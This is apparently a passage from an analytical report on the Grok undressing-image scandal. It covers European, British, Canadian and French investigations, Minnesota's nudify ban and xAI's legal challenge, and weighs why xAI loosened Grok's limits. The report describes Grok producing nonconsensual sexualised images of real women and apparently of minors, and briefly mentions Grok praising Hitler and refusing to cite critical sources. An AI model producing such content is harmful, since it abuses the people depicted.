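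Malaysia and Indonesia reacted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January. European regulators have been slower, but some of their cases address whether X assessed the danger before it gave everyone the image editor, an important question that American courts may not reach.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal case into whether X had met these duties for Grok. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over unrelated breaches, including misleading blue ticks.

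If X never made an assessment, the Commission could find a breach without showing that anybody wanted the images. Any assessment X did make would be among the most valuable documents in the affair, because it should record what the company expected to happen.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In February, however, it said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. This is a serious gap, since the app produced more explicit material than Grok's account did.

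Data protection law covers the app as well as X. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to process it and must build suitable protections into its product from the start. Britain's Information Commissioner opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU because its European company is in Dublin, opened an inquiry two weeks later. KQED still described the European cases as investigations in summer 2026.

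Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that safeguards were missing and that xAI and X had broken the country's privacy law. His finding on the safeguards carries more weight than the allegations in the American suits because it comes from an official investigation, but it doesn't establish why they were missing. He can make recommendations and take a company to court, but he cannot fine it himself.

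Prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal investigation of X in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithm, and later added Grok's output, including sexual deepfakes. When they searched X's offices in February 2026, they also summoned Musk and Yaccarino for voluntary interviews in April. Neither the search nor the summonses are charges. Because prosecutors can seize internal messages and pursue individuals as well as companies, they may learn more about who decided what than a regulator that asks X for its policies.

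### Can a state ban the tool itself?

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). That is 200 times what Virginia is seeking for each violation. Minnesota has to prove only that a company's service let people make the images, not that the company deceived anyone. The law came too late to punish xAI for January, but it makes any future loosening of Grok's limits much more expensive.

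xAI challenged the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On 31 July a judge refused to halt it before it took effect, as MPR News' *Judge denies X.AI effort to halt ban on tech* (2026) reports. The company had waited three months before suing, which counted against its claim that the matter was urgent, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026).

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank again refused to block the law, even though the US Justice Department had supported Musk's side, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state". In other words, the harm the images might do to the public outweighed the harm the ban might do to xAI.

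The company's objection has some basis in American law. Courts generally expect a law that restricts speech because of its content to restrict no more than necessary. Techdirt, which is critical of both Musk and undressing apps, argues that Minnesota's law fails this test. A company that can't reliably tell whether an image shows a consenting adult might respond to fines of this size by refusing legitimate images too.

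But the First Amendment argument could weaken xAI's defense in other lawsuits. If Grok's pictures are xAI's own speech, they are not information from "another" provider, and Section 230 would not protect the company when the people in them sue. xAI could instead argue that the speech belongs to its users, but it would then be defending their freedom to make images that it says have no place in Grok. The September ruling only denied xAI a temporary block on the law, so the company can still try to have it struck down.

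## Did Musk loosen the limits to gain users, or for other reasons?

The Post linked the loosening of Grok's limits to Musk's push for users, but at least three other reasons are plausible. Musk may have objected to refusals as a form of censorship. xAI may have been too rushed and too short of safety staff to think about what it was releasing. Or it may have been following a market that was becoming more permissive anyway. These reasons can overlap, and xAI may have had different ones for its companions, Spicy mode and photo editing on X. Most of the American lawsuits could succeed without proof of why xAI loosened the limits.

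### Did Musk give an order?

Nobody has published a message in which Musk told engineers to allow sexual content, or an account from a witness who saw or heard him do so. Either would be the best evidence of an order. However, there is evidence that he put pressure on staff, some of it against limits, and that he approved of what xAI released.

| What Musk did | Who says so | What it is evidence of |
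|---|---|---|
| Pressed staff to make Grok more popular and people's chats longer | Unnamed people, in Siddiqui and colleagues | Pressure for growth |
| Sent engineers messages asking for a more "based" Grok | Ashley St. Clair, in Siddiqui and colleagues | An instruction about Grok's character, with no mention of sex |
| Complained to staff about restrictions on Imagine | One unnamed source, in Gold | Pressure against limits that the source does not identify |
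| Tried to make the model "more unhinged" | One unnamed former employee, in Field | Pressure for a less restrained Grok |
| Promoted Ani | Musk's own posts | Approval of the companions |
| Said American users could make topless images of imaginary adults | Musk's own post | Approval of some nudity |
| Shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | Musk's own post | Approval of the craze, at least as a joke |

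St. Clair comes closest to describing an order, because she says she saw Musk's messages. If she is right, he told engineers directly how Grok should behave, so he is unlikely to have left its limits entirely to other people. But Siddiqui and colleagues do not date the messages, so he may have sent them well before 2025. An engineer whose boss wanted a more "based" chatbot would also be more likely to let it insult a politician than to teach it to write erotica. St. Clair's account therefore fits a dislike of censorship better than a plan to attract users with sexual content.

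Musk probably did not approve every change. When Grok briefly refused to use sources critical of him in February 2025, Igor Babuschkin said that "Elon was not involved at any point", Fortune reports.

Musk's complaint about Imagine is the strongest hint in the table because he made it only a few weeks before the surge. The Intelligibberish blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* concludes that his message was "fewer limits, not more". That is a fair guess at how his staff took the complaint, but Gold's source does not say that Musk asked anyone to remove a limit.

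Musk joined in the bikini-picture craze with a joke at his own expense. According to Masnick and Bode in *Grok stories*, a user had already asked Grok to put a bikini on a well-known photo of the actor Ben Affleck smoking, and Musk asked it to replace Affleck's head with his own.

### A bet on engagement

A company that loosened its limits to increase engagement would probably put sexual content where it brought people back, reward long use, and watch its usage figures closely. The companions fit this well. Users earned Ani's lingerie by talking to her, and xAI's instructions for other characters included ways to revive a stalling chat. Musk's behaviour in January also fits, because he posted repeatedly about Grok's new model and rising usage as criticism of the images grew.

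However, the people who described Musk's pressure for popularity are not quoted as saying that he suggested sex as the way to achieve it. Siddiqui and colleagues make that connection themselves, based on all their interviews and documents. They may well be right, but there are many ways to pursue more users, including making a better chatbot.

Other companies had similar incentives. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Post that AI companies were trying to show that their user bases were growing and that they had things "that people will pay for". Yet OpenAI considered erotic chat and gave it up. Some of its investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial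 Times reporting.

xAI could reasonably have reached a different answer, because Grok was so much smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts ChatGPT's under-age users alone at 100 million a week. Grok's app had an estimated 47 million monthly users of all ages in December 2025. If erotic chat attracted ten million new people, OpenAI would hardly notice, but Grok's app would grow by about a fifth. xAI also had fewer business customers to embarrass. Sexual content was therefore a better bet for a company that was far behind, whether or not anyone at xAI did this sum.

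Two facts suggest that engagement was not the only reason. xAI released a loosely restricted image generator in August 2024, long before Musk's reported campaign for longer chats, and limited it to paying subscribers. By March 2026, xAI had also ended free image generation and cut some subscribers' quotas, which would be surprising if its top priority were increasing the time people spent with Grok. Computing costs may explain the cuts, however, so they are only weak evidence of what xAI wanted a year earlier.

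### Musk's objection to refusals

Musk disliked restrictions on AI before he pushed to gain users. In 2023 he contrasted xAI's "maximally truth-seeking" AI with competitors he considered "woke", and that November xAI advertised Grok's willingness to answer "spicy questions". In August 2024 he called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" Goldman (2024) thought, in Fortune, that this boast was based on the new version's "deliberate lack of substantial guardrails". According to Fortune, Musk was arguing by February 2025 that fewer guardrails made Grok maximally truth-seeking. Grok also had an "Unhinged Mode" by then.

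xAI loosened Grok's limits on many subjects, including some with little commercial appeal, as one would expect if Musk objected to the limits as censorship. Grok was vulgar and willing to make offensive pictures of politicians before xAI sold any sexual characters. The former employee cited by Field gave the same motive, saying Musk was making the model more unhinged because Musk saw safety as, in a sense, censorship. The employee was interpreting Musk's beliefs and had left unhappy with the company's direction, but Musk's public statements over three years make the interpretation easy to accept.

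However, Musk's philosophy is a poor justification for undressing people. A chatbot that won't answer a question about crime statistics may be withholding something true, but refusing to put a stranger in a bikini withholds no truth because the picture would be false. xAI's lawyers made a similar distinction in July 2026, when the company sued a user over abusive images. In a passage that Masnick and Bode quote, they wrote that Grok "may be open and truth-seeking but is not a safe harbor" for abuse. They also cited a usage policy that by then banned "undressing or nudifying real persons". Press reports in January had quoted only a ban on pornographic likenesses, so xAI may have added the clearer rule after the scandal.

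Musk also wanted some limits. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI over his dismissal, alleges in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's stated goal was for Grok to reject anything he perceived as "woke". According to Kim, clumsy instructions to correct a supposed bias led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025; xAI blamed bad code. If Kim is right, Musk disliked particular restrictions, especially ones he associated with his political opponents, and was happy to impose others. It would also mean that xAI changed Grok for one purpose and got a much worse result that nobody had asked for.

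Musk may simply have found a rude, flirtatious chatbot funny, without having any theory of censorship or plan to gain users. Siddiqui and colleagues note that he marketed Tesla's cars with the term "S3XY" and proposed a university whose initials would have formed a lewd word.

These motives are hard to separate from the commercial one, because xAI was using Grok's lack of restrictions as a selling point. Musk could sincerely believe that refusals were censorship and also expect people to choose Grok because it refused less. The clearest test would be a case where he kept a loose limit even though he knew it was driving users away, but there is no public example of that.

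### Hurry and neglect

xAI was certainly in a hurry. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety reports, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told staff the following February, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He said it after the scandal, and to explain a reorganisation, but it is hard to imagine that he had been recommending patience in December.

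Neglect tends to produce failures that break a company's own rules and that nobody has tried to sell. Many of the pictures on X fit this pattern. xAI's policy banned the sexualisation of children, and Insurance Journal noted in January that Grok was apparently violating it. The craze also seems to have started among people who consented. Intelligibberish reports that the detection company Copyleaks traced it to adult performers who used Grok to make sexualised pictures of themselves for marketing, and that other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had not agreed. An engineer who thought only of the performers might have seen no problem with the tool.

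Kim's complaint contains the best public evidence that Musk wanted more caution than his staff exercised. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test properly for safety, and that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, ignored these instructions. Ba allegedly called AI safety "useless" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. Kim also says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, and that Musk had to intervene.

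Kim's allegations show little about what Musk wanted on sexual content, because his warnings were mainly about other dangers. Arguing that he was doing what Musk wanted also helps Kim's case, since it makes his dismissal look like retaliation by Ba. Even on Kim's account, Musk did little about Ba. On 12 September Musk told Kim that Ba had been unable to name any rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. Ba fired Kim three days later. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, and Musk did not reply. Ba kept his position until he left the following February.

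Kim's description of Musk seems to contradict Field's source, who said Musk equated safety with censorship. Both could be right, because "safety" covers different things. Someone can want a model tested for its ability to help with anthrax and still be irritated when it refuses to tell a dirty joke. A person with those views might pay little attention to undressing, which is neither a catastrophe nor a matter of free expression.

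X's staff and consumer groups had given warnings, so neglect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. xAI also didn't allow Spicy mode on uploaded photos in August, so someone there had thought about real people. The shortage of safety staff was partly deliberate, since X had cut engineers to make way for Grok. When people criticised xAI for having no safety team, Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and that Tesla and SpaceX had no such team either. A company that chooses to work this way is responsible for what it misses, although it may not have wanted the result.

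### Was the market loosening anyway?

xAI was not the first company to sell sexual conversation with a chatbot, and it could have copied much of Ani's design from smaller companion apps. Field's second source thought the company rarely tried anything original. "If something hasn't been done before we're not going to do it," he said.

Among the large AI companies, though, xAI went first, while OpenAI and Meta held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the adult mode for ChatGPT three months after xAI released Ani, saying the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". xAI therefore can't have been copying OpenAI's announcement, although it may have sensed that attitudes in the industry were changing.

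OpenAI's plan was also much narrower than what xAI sold. According to Parameter, it would have let adults who passed an age check have explicit text conversations, but OpenAI would have continued to restrict explicit images, audio and video. A sexual picture of a colleague harms someone outside the conversation, whereas an erotic story about invented people mainly concerns the adult who asked for it. A company can allow such stories and still bar such pictures, as OpenAI planned to do, so xAI's tolerance for adult fiction does not explain why Grok edited photos of real women.

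OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make them produce even fictional sexual content reliably, The Next Web reports. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, described the general problem to Business Insider in 2025, saying that a company without a "hard line" against unpleasant material faces "more gray areas". xAI presumably had the same difficulty, but it released its products anyway.

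OpenAI also struggled to keep children out. Its age-detection system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, The Decoder reports. With 100 million under-age users a week, that could give as many as 12 million children access to erotic chat. The company's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI first intended to launch the mode in December 2025, then in early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. In September the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

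xAI had no large competitor to imitate on pictures of real people. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest companies typically placed strict limits on making and editing images, partly to prevent fake content about celebrities. Harris told them that the industry's early reluctance to allow realistic images of real people was fading. But a company can allow harmless edits, such as putting a friend on a mountain top, without letting users undress people. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all made that distinction when Reuters tested them in January.

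Grok may instead have discouraged its rivals from offering sexual content. TechSpot linked OpenAI investors' worries to the pressure and legal threats that xAI faced over the undressing images. A company merely following the market might have withdrawn its adult features when OpenAI gave up on its own, but SpaceX was still selling Spicy mode in May 2026.

### Which reason fits each product?

The best-supported explanation for the companions is that xAI was betting on engagement. Musk's dislike of refusals could explain why xAI let Ani talk about sex, and competition from smaller apps could explain much of the design, but neither explains why xAI made users earn the lingerie. Musk's own role is less certain. He wanted longer chats and promoted the companions, but staff could have chosen how to lengthen the chats.

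The motive for Spicy mode is harder to judge. It was deliberate, so neglect cannot explain it, and no large rival had a similar feature to copy. Musk's objection to refusals explains it slightly better than a desire for engagement does, because xAI had marketed Grok as the chatbot with fewer limits since 2023, and Musk later defended topless images of imaginary adults by comparing them with what an R-rated film can show. But xAI also expected people to pay for its image and video tools, and Musk may not have distinguished between the two reasons.

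xAI most likely offered the photo editor to everyone on X to get more people using Grok, which is an ordinary business goal. Launching it without adequate safeguards for the people in the photos looks more like neglect than a plan to attract users by letting them undress strangers in photos, but the neglect was serious because staff had warned of the danger. Musk's known irritation with restrictions probably made it worse by discouraging anyone from proposing new ones.

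Neglect is a much better explanation for what happened in December than for what happened in January, because Musk knew by 2 January what people were doing with the tool, yet X took another week to impose its first restriction.
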